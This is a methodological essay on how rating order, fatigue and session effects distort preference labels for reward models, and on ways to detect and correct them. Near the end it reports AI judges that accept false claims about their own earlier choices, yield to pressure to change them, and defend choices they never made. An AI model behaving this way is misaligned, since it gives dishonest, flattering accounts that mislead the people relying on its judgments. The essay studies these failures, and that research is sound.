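In the first four columns, each kind appears once in every position and directly follows each of the other kinds once. No kind follows itself in these columns, so a developer couldn't measure the effect of a second dangerous request in a row. A fifth column repeats the last kind with a new pair, so all 16 possible successions occur exactly once.

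Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, explain that such a square exists for every even number of items. They assign the items to the square at random and redraw the assignment for each new block, so no single order repeats throughout the data. They found that this design can identify the best of several closely matched items more reliably than a fully random order. Their raters were language models, but the square, which dates from 1949, works for any kind of rater.

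Conversations limit what a developer can shuffle, because the second turn must follow the first. The developer can still randomize the order of whole conversations, or have raters judge stored conversations instead of live ones. Within each kind of task, each answer should appear on the left for half the raters and on the right for the other half. The side should not depend on where the better answer was in the previous pair.

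### Hidden repeats

A developer can measure how consistent raters are by showing them some pairs twice without telling them. Such repeats are already a common check for careless work. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analyzed, 10 of every 100 items were repeats. To measure sequence effects, the developer should repeat some pairs within the same session, perhaps 30 comparisons later, and others after several days.

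A variation on the earlier medical example shows why both intervals matter. Suppose a rater's chance of picking the more cautious answer is 88% in some sessions and 50% in others, depending on mood. On average, the rater gives the same answer to both copies of a pair 64.5% of the time if they fall in the same session, and 57.3% of the time if they fall in different sessions with unrelated moods. A rater unaffected by mood, whose chance is always 73%, would repeat an earlier choice 61% of the time at either interval. The retest studies so far don't allow this comparison because they measured only one interval or did not control it.

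Forgetting could produce a similar gap, because a rater may remember a choice from half an hour ago but not one from last week. Swapping the sides of the two responses makes a repeat harder to recognize. The developer could also take repeats two hours apart and compare those within one session with those separated by a long break. The time for forgetting would be the same, so a difference would suggest an effect of the session itself.

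### Tests on the finished data

A regression can estimate how the last comparison affects the present one. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for the rater's recent history:

log-odds of choosing left = (a − b) + β + γ · S + θ · D · M

Here a and b are the scores of the left and right answers, and β is the side bias. S is +1 if the rater chose left last time and −1 if the rater chose right. D is how much longer the left answer is than the right one, in hundreds of words, and M is how much longer the answers in the last pair were than usual, in the same units. A positive γ means that the rater tends to repeat the last side. Suppose θ is −0.2, the left answer is 100 words longer than the right one, and the last pair was 100 words longer than usual. The left answer's score advantage then falls by 0.2, so if the two answers are equally good, the rater would pick the left one 45% of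 the time.

In the regression, the developer has to multiply the length of the last pair by the difference in length between the present answers. A run of long answers can make a rater less tolerant of length, but this changes the choice only if one of the present answers is longer. The developer can replace length with other features, such as caution or sympathy. The regression should also include which side had the better answer last time, because its influence can hide the effect of the last choice, as it did in the dot-cloud experiment.

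Other raters' choices can be used to estimate a − b, but those raters need to have seen the pair in different orders. Otherwise, as in the translation data, the estimate includes any shift that the raters share.

A rater's lasting habits can look like an effect of the last choice. A rater who picks the left answer 60% of the time repeats the last side in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, even if each choice is independent. If half of the raters lean left and half lean right to this degree, the pool has no average side bias but still repeats sides 52% of the time. A shuffle test estimates how large an effect chance and lasting habits would produce on their own. It rearranges each rater's comparisons within a session thousands of times, keeping each choice with its pair, and reruns the regression each time. If few of the shuffled orders produce an effect as large as the one in the real order, chance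 and lasting habits are unlikely to explain the real effect. Shuffling within short blocks of around 20 comparisons also preserves most of any slow drift, so that drift isn't mistaken for an influence of the last item. Successive turns in a live conversation resemble one another anyway, so the test has to shuffle whole conversations.

The developer can check for the effect of a new guideline or model by comparing raters' choices just before and just after it is introduced. New guidelines and models often arrive together, so raters should also judge a fixed set of old pairs in every batch. If their choices on the old pairs change, the new model's answers can't be directly responsible, though seeing better answers may have raised the raters' standards. Giving the guidelines to a random half of the raters a week early helps separate the guidelines' effect from the model's. If only that half's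 choices change that week, the guidelines are the likely cause.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters favor shorter answers after reading a run of long ones. Without an effect, raters choose the shorter of two equally good answers 50% of the time. The developer wants to detect a rise to 53%, the same shift as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and find a real shift of this size 80% of the time. The usual values for these targets are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of comparisons needed in each condition is

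n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The total is about 8,700 comparisons, or a tenth of Anthropic's first dataset. These don't have to be extra labels, because the ordinary comparisons can serve as the test if the collection is randomized.

The calculation assumes independent choices, so it understates the requirement if each condition goes to a separate group of raters. The design effect of 20.9 from the earlier example would raise it to about 91,000 choices in each condition. The developer can avoid most of this increase by having every rater work under both conditions in random order. A rater's lasting taste for short answers then affects both conditions equally and cancels out when the two are compared.

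Close pairs are also more informative. Detecting the same influence, 0.12 on the Bradley–Terry scale, between answers 3 points apart would take more than five times as many comparisons. Hidden repeats require fewer comparisons because session effects as large as those in the medical example produce a larger gap. About 700 repeats at each interval would be enough to detect the difference between 64.5% and 57.3%.

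### The rater-state audit plan

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests for a more specific effect, in which distress makes raters prefer unconditional emotional validation. Since developers rarely measure distress directly, the plan relies on four substitutes:

- the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent tasks, or in the whole batch at that time if the data don't identify raters
- the length of sessions and the gaps between judgments, from the timestamps
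- groups of prompts on similar topics
- sudden changes in the labels, especially when the guidelines, the model or the vendor's policies change

The substitutes could help distinguish two ways that distress might affect raters' choices. If raters carry strain from separate safety work into ordinary comparisons, their choices should depend on which tasks the vendor assigned earlier, perhaps with a delay. If the comparisons themselves are distressing, choices should shift within a session as the share of sensitive prompts rises. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if labels stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes, or if choices didn't drift within sessions. Drift that remained after these controls and followed the substitutes would support the hypothesis.

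Even then, something other than distress could explain the result. A vendor may give sensitive prompts to people with relevant experience, who may already have different views about sympathy. A sympathetic response may also be the right one for many sensitive prompts. The clearest test would be to assign the sensitive tasks at random, within ethical limits, and compare raters' choices on the same neutral pairs.

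Outsiders without access to the labels can carry out only the part of the plan that examines finished models. This part uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt and measures features such as how early in an answer validation appears and how often the model suggests outside help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot on three stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B to check that the measures work. They say the pilot could not trace any pattern back to the raters' state. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for new comparisons used to train Tulu, so a pattern might have come from GPT-4o instead.

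### What might prevent the effects

There is reasonable evidence for using practice items. The previous score's influence weakened as reliable workers in the translation task went through a batch, and the workers who judged circles learned most of the range within a few items. A developer could treat the first few dozen labels as practice at the start of a project and again when a new model arrives. But these findings come from scoring tasks, and neither study compared people who had practiced with people who hadn't. The effect in the translation task also hadn't disappeared by the end.

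Fixed reference examples are meant to give raters a constant standard. In DeCarlo and Cross's experiment with tones, comparing each tone with a fixed reference instead of the previous tone halved the share of the error that persisted from one judgment to the next. That probably overstates the benefit, since raters without reference examples aren't usually told to compare each item with the last. The translation workers had three marks on their slider to help them keep a steady scale, and still showed assimilation. A reference example can also become an anchor. The developer could check for this by using several examples at each level of quality and recording which ones each rater saw.

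The evidence for breaks and shorter sessions is mixed. Hata and colleagues' workers stayed accurate, but could stop whenever they liked. Beck and colleagues suggest that tiredness or boredom explains the fall in their labels, which appeared within 50 tweets. However, people assigned 100 screens did not show a clearly different trend from those assigned 50. Timestamps can't show whether breaks help if raters choose when to take them, because the most tired raters may stop first. A developer could test the effect of session length by randomly assigning raters to sessions of one hour or three.

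Leaving more time between items may not remove sequence effects. Link and colleagues still found them with sixty seconds between items, and a rater who reads two long answers already spends about that long on each comparison.

The experimental evidence is strongest for hiding suggestions from raters, because the experiments with altered film predictions and recommendations directly tested how such suggestions influence people. Raters should therefore not see an automatic grader's score or another person's choice before they decide. A slider can also start without a value, unlike the one in the translation task, which opened at the midpoint.

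### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model to judge some or all of their comparisons. If the developer sends each comparison in a separate call, with nothing from earlier comparisons in the input, those earlier comparisons can't influence the judgment. The model's judgments also don't vary with fatigue or mood. They can still change when the model is updated, so the developer needs to record the version used.

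Separate calls do not remove side bias. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports that eight models together chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Neutral labels reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points. Under one labeling style, telling the models to avoid position bias made them favor the second option even more. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that one model favored the second position in all three tasks, another had almost no side bias, and a third favored different sides in different tasks. As with human raters, showing each pair in both orders is safer than applying a fixed correction.

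To save money, developers often put many items into one prompt, which lets earlier items influence later scores again. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* tested this carry-over by repeating the human experiments on relevance thresholds with language models. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either irrelevant or highly relevant to a query, followed by the same moderately relevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models generally scored the later documents lower after highly relevant ones, a contrast effect in the same direction as in people. The larger Llama 2 model showed this effect in the shortest batches but a slight opposite effect in the longest.

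Li and Ding found a similar pattern in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, accepting or rejecting them one after another. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap could arise because each proposal appeared only once per batch, so the proposals left after an acceptance were slightly weaker on average. Li and Ding still found the effect in all three models when they used a regression that accounts for the quality of each proposal.

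The models also had something like a session effect. They were more lenient in some batches than in others, although the proposals were the same. In a batch where GPT-5.4-mini was one standard deviation more lenient than average, a proposal's chance of acceptance would rise from 50% to about 75%.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge harmful comments and short student answers in random batches of 25. Putting the same items into new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, but the models separated good items from bad ones, as judged by people, about as well as before. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. Trivial edits to the prompt also changed some decisions, so some of this was ordinary instability, but new batches changed at least 4 percentage points more in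 every case. On an easier task, sorting reviews by star rating, new batches changed only 3–4% of decisions.

Xie and Alanwar also edited single batches to find the source of the influence. Substituting different earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and substituting different texts for the other items changed 9–26%. The models' judgments therefore depended on both the other items and their own earlier answers, the same two influences psychologists try to separate in people. Taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch left more than half of the changes, partly because the same items were still in the prompt together. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Most of the extra computation comes from processing the same instructions repeatedly, and a developer can avoid much of it by storing the processed instructions for reuse.

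Even with one item per call, the prompt can include an earlier score, for example when a model judges a revised answer. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models 20 fixed texts to rate from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which was random and always below 4. The note lowered the average rating in seven of the models, by as much as 0.7 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the note reduced the effect. Because the note also described the text as a revision, the score may not account for the whole effect.

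A longer conversation creates similar problems. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them in the next turn that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement in 4–33% of trials. Some of the nine may have relied on the reasons they had written in the first turn. When Wu had the models give only their choice in that turn, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. In a separate test that reported the choice correctly but explicitly pressured the model to change it, the typical model did so 91% of the time. A second question in the same conversation is therefore a poor test of whether a model would make the same choice again. To test that, the developer needs a new call that contains neither the first choice nor the reasons for it.

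## Correcting ratings that have already been collected

A developer can use the recorded order of the ratings in a finished dataset to estimate sequence effects and try to remove them, though it is too late to add random orders or hidden repeats. Researchers have published several ways to do this for scores, but pairwise labels need a different formula. With both kinds of data, it is hard to tell whether a rater's later judgments are mistakes or changes of mind.

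### From ratings back to impressions

Mozer and colleagues had participants rate the gap between two dots, and treated each rating as a distorted report of the participant's impression of the gap. They corrected for personal bias (rating every gap too high or too low), compression (using too little of the scale) and the influence of earlier trials.

Suppose a participant's ratings are half a point too high on average and spread only 80% as widely as they should be around the scale's midpoint of 5.5. Removing the bias turns a rating of 4 into 3.5, and removing the compression turns that into 3.0. If the previous gap was long and pulled the rating up by 0.2, the corrected rating is 2.8.

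The influence of earlier trials is the hardest part to remove, because the earlier impressions are hidden too. Mozer and colleagues used a conditional random field, a statistical model that estimates a whole series of hidden values together. If each rating depends partly on the previous impression, it is also evidence about that impression. An unusually high rating for the fifth gap, for example, suggests that the fourth gap looked long. The best estimate of each impression therefore uses later ratings as well as earlier ones.

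The table shows how much further each correction reduced the error in the ratings.

| Correction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Personal bias | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Compression | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Order effects | 5.0% | 4.1% |

Removing personal bias helped more than the other two corrections combined. Pairwise comparison already cancels this bias, so a developer with pairwise labels could expect only gains like those in the last two rows.

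The method also needed gaps of known length to learn how strongly earlier trials affect a rating, but a language model's answers have no known quality that could be used in the same way.

### Correction without right answers

Mozer, Link and Pashler removed this requirement in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments* (2011). Their method estimates both the impressions and the rule by which recent judgments distort the next one. It starts with a guess at the impressions, then alternates between using the impressions to estimate the rule and using the rule to improve the impressions, until the estimates settle.

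In a simplified example, a rater scores four items on a scale from 1 to 9, and the second and fourth are the same item, B. Each rating rises by k for every point the previous rating was above 5, and falls by k for every point it was below.

| Item | Rating | Previous rating minus 5 | Starting impression | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | +3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
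| C | 2 | +1 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| B | 4 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each item's impression starts as its average rating. B's rating was one point above its average after a high rating and one point below after a low one. The value of k that best fits these deviations is 6/19, or 0.316. Since C followed a 6, its rating was about 0.32 too high, and its impression falls to 1.68. C's rating now deviates from its impression too, and including that deviation in the fit raises k to 0.332 in the second round. Further rounds bring k to 1/3 and C's impression to 1.67.

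The example works because B appears once after a high rating and once after a low one. If every item appeared only once, or always after the same item, an analyst could not tell from the ratings how much of a score came from the item and how much from its position. The translation data described earlier had this problem.

Mozer and colleagues tested the method on ratings of the distance between dots, the desirability of films based on their advertisements, and the morality of actions. They report that it significantly improved the recovered impressions. The dots are the easiest case to check, because only they have a true value to compare against.

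Whether a correction is worthwhile depends partly on the cost of new ratings. A second complete round with independent errors would halve the squared error, lowering the RMSE by 29%. Correcting for order effects could match this only if they caused at least half of the squared error. A correction that lowers the RMSE by 5% is worth about as much as 11% more ratings. But if the second-round raters saw the items in the same order, their errors would not be independent. The new round would then repeat much of the distortion, making the correction more valuable.

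### Rebuilding a ranking

The early scores in Wang and Pananjady's circle experiments were bunched together because the workers were still learning the range of sizes. Wang and Pananjady model an item's score as its rank among the items seen so far divided by t + 1, where t is the item's position in the sequence. The correction recovers each item's rank by multiplying its score by t + 1 and rounding to the nearest possible rank, then inserts the item into a list at that rank.

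The table applies this to the order that misled most workers, with the circles numbered from 1 (smallest) to 5 (largest).

| Position | Circle | Score under the model | Score × (t + 1) | List so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

In the raw scores, circle 2 is smaller than circle 1. The correction puts circle 2 in second place, as it would for any score between 0.25 and 0.42.

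Wang and Pananjady prove that if the items come in random order and each score is off by at most δ, the method misplaces items by an average of at most a constant times δ, as a share of the list's length. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ranking by raw scores, in contrast, can misplace the first item badly even when the scores contain no errors, because the first item always gets 0.5.

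The formula corrects too much if the raters already know roughly what to expect. A second version represents this knowledge as n₀ imaginary items that the rater saw before the first real one, and replaces t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. A larger n₀ keeps the corrected ranking closer to the raw scores.

The results for real workers depended on the experiment and on n₀. When all 120 orders of five circles were equally common, the raw scores gave a good ranking and the correction made it worse, especially with a small n₀. In the experiment with two blocks of five circles, the correction helped when n₀ was 5 or 10, but when n₀ was 0 it replaced the original errors with opposite ones. The correction also improved on the raw ranking in the experiment that used the table's order, but Wang and Pananjady had designed that order to make the raw scores give a wrong ranking.

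Wang and Pananjady suggest that a developer could choose n₀ by comparing two raters who saw the same items in the same order and picking the value that brings their corrected rankings close together. But two raters who made the same early mistakes would already agree, so agreement between raters who saw different orders would be a better test. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking to identify cases that deserve a second look, not to replace the raw scores.

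A rater who has already scored thousands of answers would have a large n₀, so the correction would change little. It matters more for the first scores in a project or after a new model is introduced.

### A Bradley–Terry model with session terms

A developer with pairwise labels could adapt the method Koren used for film ratings, which gives short-lived influences their own terms so that they distort the estimates of lasting influences less. The model below does this by extending the Bradley–Terry formula. No one appears to have published a test of the complete model on reward-model data.

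log-odds of choosing left = c · (a − b) + β + γ · S + φ · D

Here a and b are the reward model's scores for the left and right answers. The other terms describe the rater and the session:

| Term | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| c | How strongly the rater responds to differences in quality in this session | 1 |
| β | The rater's side bias | 0 |
| γ | The rater's tendency to repeat the last side chosen; S is +1 if that was left and −1 if it was right | 0 |
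| φ | The rater's extra liking for a feature, such as length, in this session; D is how much more of the feature the left answer has | 0 |

The regression for detecting sequence effects linked a rater's preference for length to the length of the previous pair. The new term, φ, can vary from session to session, whatever the cause.

Suppose the left answer is better by 1 and 100 words longer. In this session c is 0.8, β is 0.1, γ is 0.2 and φ is −0.3 per hundred words. If the rater chose left last time, the log-odds of choosing left again are 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.8, a 69% chance. If the rater chose right last time, the chance of choosing left is 60%. With every term at its default (c = 1 and the others 0), it would be 73%.

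Training adjusts the reward model and the extra terms together to minimize

sum of −ln(probability of each recorded choice) + λ₁(c − 1)² + λ₂β² + λ₃γ² + λ₄φ²

with the penalties summed over all raters and sessions. Koren likewise pulled most of his terms towards zero but the scale factor towards 1, because a factor of zero would mean that a film's general popularity made no difference to the user's rating. The penalty on c has another use here. Doubling every c and halving every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the labels alone cannot fix the size of the scores. Pulling c towards 1 does.

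The session terms change how much the reward model learns from each label. Suppose a rater is unusually impatient in one session, with a φ of −0.5, and the left answer is 200 words longer. If the scores are equal, the model gives a 73% probability that the rater will choose the shorter answer. When the rater does so, training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary formula, because the rater's impatience in that session already explains much of the choice.

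After training, the developer sets the extra terms to their defaults and uses only the score. Koren likewise left out the day terms when predicting for new days, but kept the user's usual scale factor. A reward model doesn't predict a particular rater's choices, so the developer sets its scale factor back to 1.

One session often contains too few comparisons for a good estimate of φ. With 50 close pairs whose lengths differ by about 100 words, the standard error is about 0.28. If raters' tastes typically vary by 0.3 between sessions, a suitable penalty would shrink the estimate by almost half, so the model would remove only about half of the shift. Adding more features makes the problem worse, so the developer should choose a few in advance.

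The extra terms almost always improve the fit to the labels used in training, so a better fit is not evidence that the correction works. A stronger test is whether the corrected scores predict choices in new sessions better than uncorrected scores do. Each rater in those sessions should see the pairs in a separate random order, with each response shown equally often on the left and on the right across raters.

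### Mistakes and changes of mind

The model cannot remove a shift that all raters share throughout the data. If everyone is impatient with long answers, the reward model gives those answers lower scores, because the penalties limit how much of the impatience the session terms absorb. The mix of tasks can also cause errors. If a session contains only medical questions, the model cannot distinguish a rater's temporary preference for caution from a real advantage of caution in medical answers.

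Even when a change in ratings clearly comes from one rater, the developer has to decide whether to remove it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using choices about kidney transplants. In each of three to five sessions, 404 people made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients. The patients differed in features such as the years of life a successful transplant would add, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled.

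Depending on the scenario, 6–20% of answers to the repeated choices differed from the person's usual answer. People were most consistent when nearly all the features favored the same patient.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Each model learned the importance of eight features from only 60 choices, so much of the disagreement must be noise. But if the noise was the same size in every session, it wouldn't explain why agreement fell as the sessions got further apart.

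The 147 participants whose answers and models were most stable came to rely on fewer features over time. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, and the choices are consistent with both. The participants may have been mentally tired and saved effort by looking only at the features that mattered most, which would make their early choices the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later choices better.

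Another 153 people had unstable answers and unstable models. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its predictions for this group became steadily worse in three of four tests. These people's criteria or level of care had probably changed, because constant carelessness would make the predictions poor but not progressively worse.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that when a person's choices change, a developer might give the recent ones more weight if the change is legitimate, and use a training method that tolerates noise if it is not. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, because choices alone don't show whether a change is legitimate. Reasons are imperfect evidence too, since the people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had not made.

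A correction based on the wrong explanation can erase a real change of opinion. Suppose raters are indifferent to caution in the first half of a project but rate cautious answers 1 point higher in the second half. With equal amounts of data from each half, the model with session terms would estimate the value of caution at about 0.5 points and treat both halves as temporary departures from it. But the right value would be 1 if the raters had learned that some incautious answers were dangerous, or 0 if they were still uneasy after a spell of safety labeling.

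The 2004 jump in average Netflix ratings combined a shift in the rating scale with a real improvement in how well films suited their viewers. Subtracting each month's average rating would have removed the real improvement along with the scale shift.

### The weight of old labels

A simpler response to drift is to give old labels less weight. Koren tried this on the Netflix data, with weights that decayed exponentially at various rates. His predictions improved as he slowed the decay and were best with none, even though users' tastes and how they used the star scale changed over the years. He explained that many old preferences persisted, and that old ratings also helped to show which films or users were alike. Because there were so few ratings per user, losing this information hurt the predictions more than reducing the noise helped them.

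Koren instead let the link between two ratings weaken with the time between them. If someone gave two films high ratings in the same week, the films are probably related, even if that week was long ago. Two high ratings five years apart are weaker evidence, because the person's taste may have changed. The model learned a separate decay rate for each user, but weighted errors in predicting old and new ratings equally. Together with the time-dependent biases, the decay lowered the RMSE of his model based on similar films from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

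Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, came to a different conclusion for preferences that really change. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization, multiplies the loss for each label by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is the time of the label and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In several of their experiments, γ was 0.95 and the data covered 100 time steps. A label's weight therefore halved about every 13.5 steps, and the oldest labels had less than 1% of the weight of the newest. If preferences had not changed, an estimate with these weights would be only about as precise as an unweighted one from 39 of the 100 steps.

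Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, one reward model labeled the pairs before a certain step and another labeled those after it. The models disagreed on 50% to 100% of the training pairs, depending on the run. When they disagreed on 70% or fewer, the method performed about as well as ordinary direct preference optimization. When they disagreed on more than that and the change came late, it predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points better.

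In another experiment, the preferences shifted gradually from the survey opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The time-weighted method scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference. When preferences did not change, the time-weighted method matched the ordinary one.

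These simulations assume that the newest labels are correct. If the last batch came from tired raters, the same weighting would make the reward model worse.

The results are compatible with Koren's, because the value of old labels depends on how much preferences have changed and how many labels there are. Suppose raters' preference for one kind of answer moves from 50% to 53% halfway through a project. An average of all the labels would understate the current preference by 1.5 percentage points, while discarding the older half would double the sampling variance. Keeping all the labels gives the smaller expected squared error if there are fewer than about 1,100 on this preference, and discarding the older half does if there are more. For a move from 50% to 60%, the threshold is only about 100 labels. Koren had to estimate many separate tastes from each Netflix user's few ratings, whereas the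 reward models in Son and colleagues' simulation reversed at least half of the labels.

Choosing γ is difficult in practice because Son and colleagues' theory derives it from an upper limit on the total change in preferences, which the developer has to know in advance. The theory also suggests that preferences take far more data to learn when they change. For a given amount of drift, halving the guaranteed error takes about sixteen times as many labels, compared with four times in standard results for stable preferences.

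### Newer methods for changing preferences

Several newer methods avoid applying one rate of decay to a whole dataset. *LifeAlign* (2025) describes a way to train a language model on new preferences while preserving what it learned from earlier ones. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies decay to preferences that change within a conversation, where a user's latest request may replace an earlier one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers the current preferences from example choices in its input, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it after every change.

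*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, treats the problem as a conflict between old and new values, where someone has to decide what to keep. Methods that adapt to new preferences don't make this decision for the developer. Without other evidence, they could adapt to a tired rater's choices as readily as to a considered change of opinion.

Response times might supply some of the missing information. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, evidence for the two options builds up until it reaches a threshold. It builds up faster when the options differ more, so a fast choice suggests a clear preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* argues on theoretical grounds that response times can determine features of the reward that choices alone cannot. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses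 response times to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters who disagree.

That second method assumes that all raters share one threshold, which it estimates from response times. Over a long session, a rater's threshold may fall as they become impatient. In the moderation study described earlier, participants were more than twice as fast by the 15th pair. A model with a fixed threshold could attribute this speed to growing certainty and overestimate the strength of preferences in the later labels. To correct sequence effects using response times, a developer would need to let the threshold change during the session and check the result against repeated pairs.
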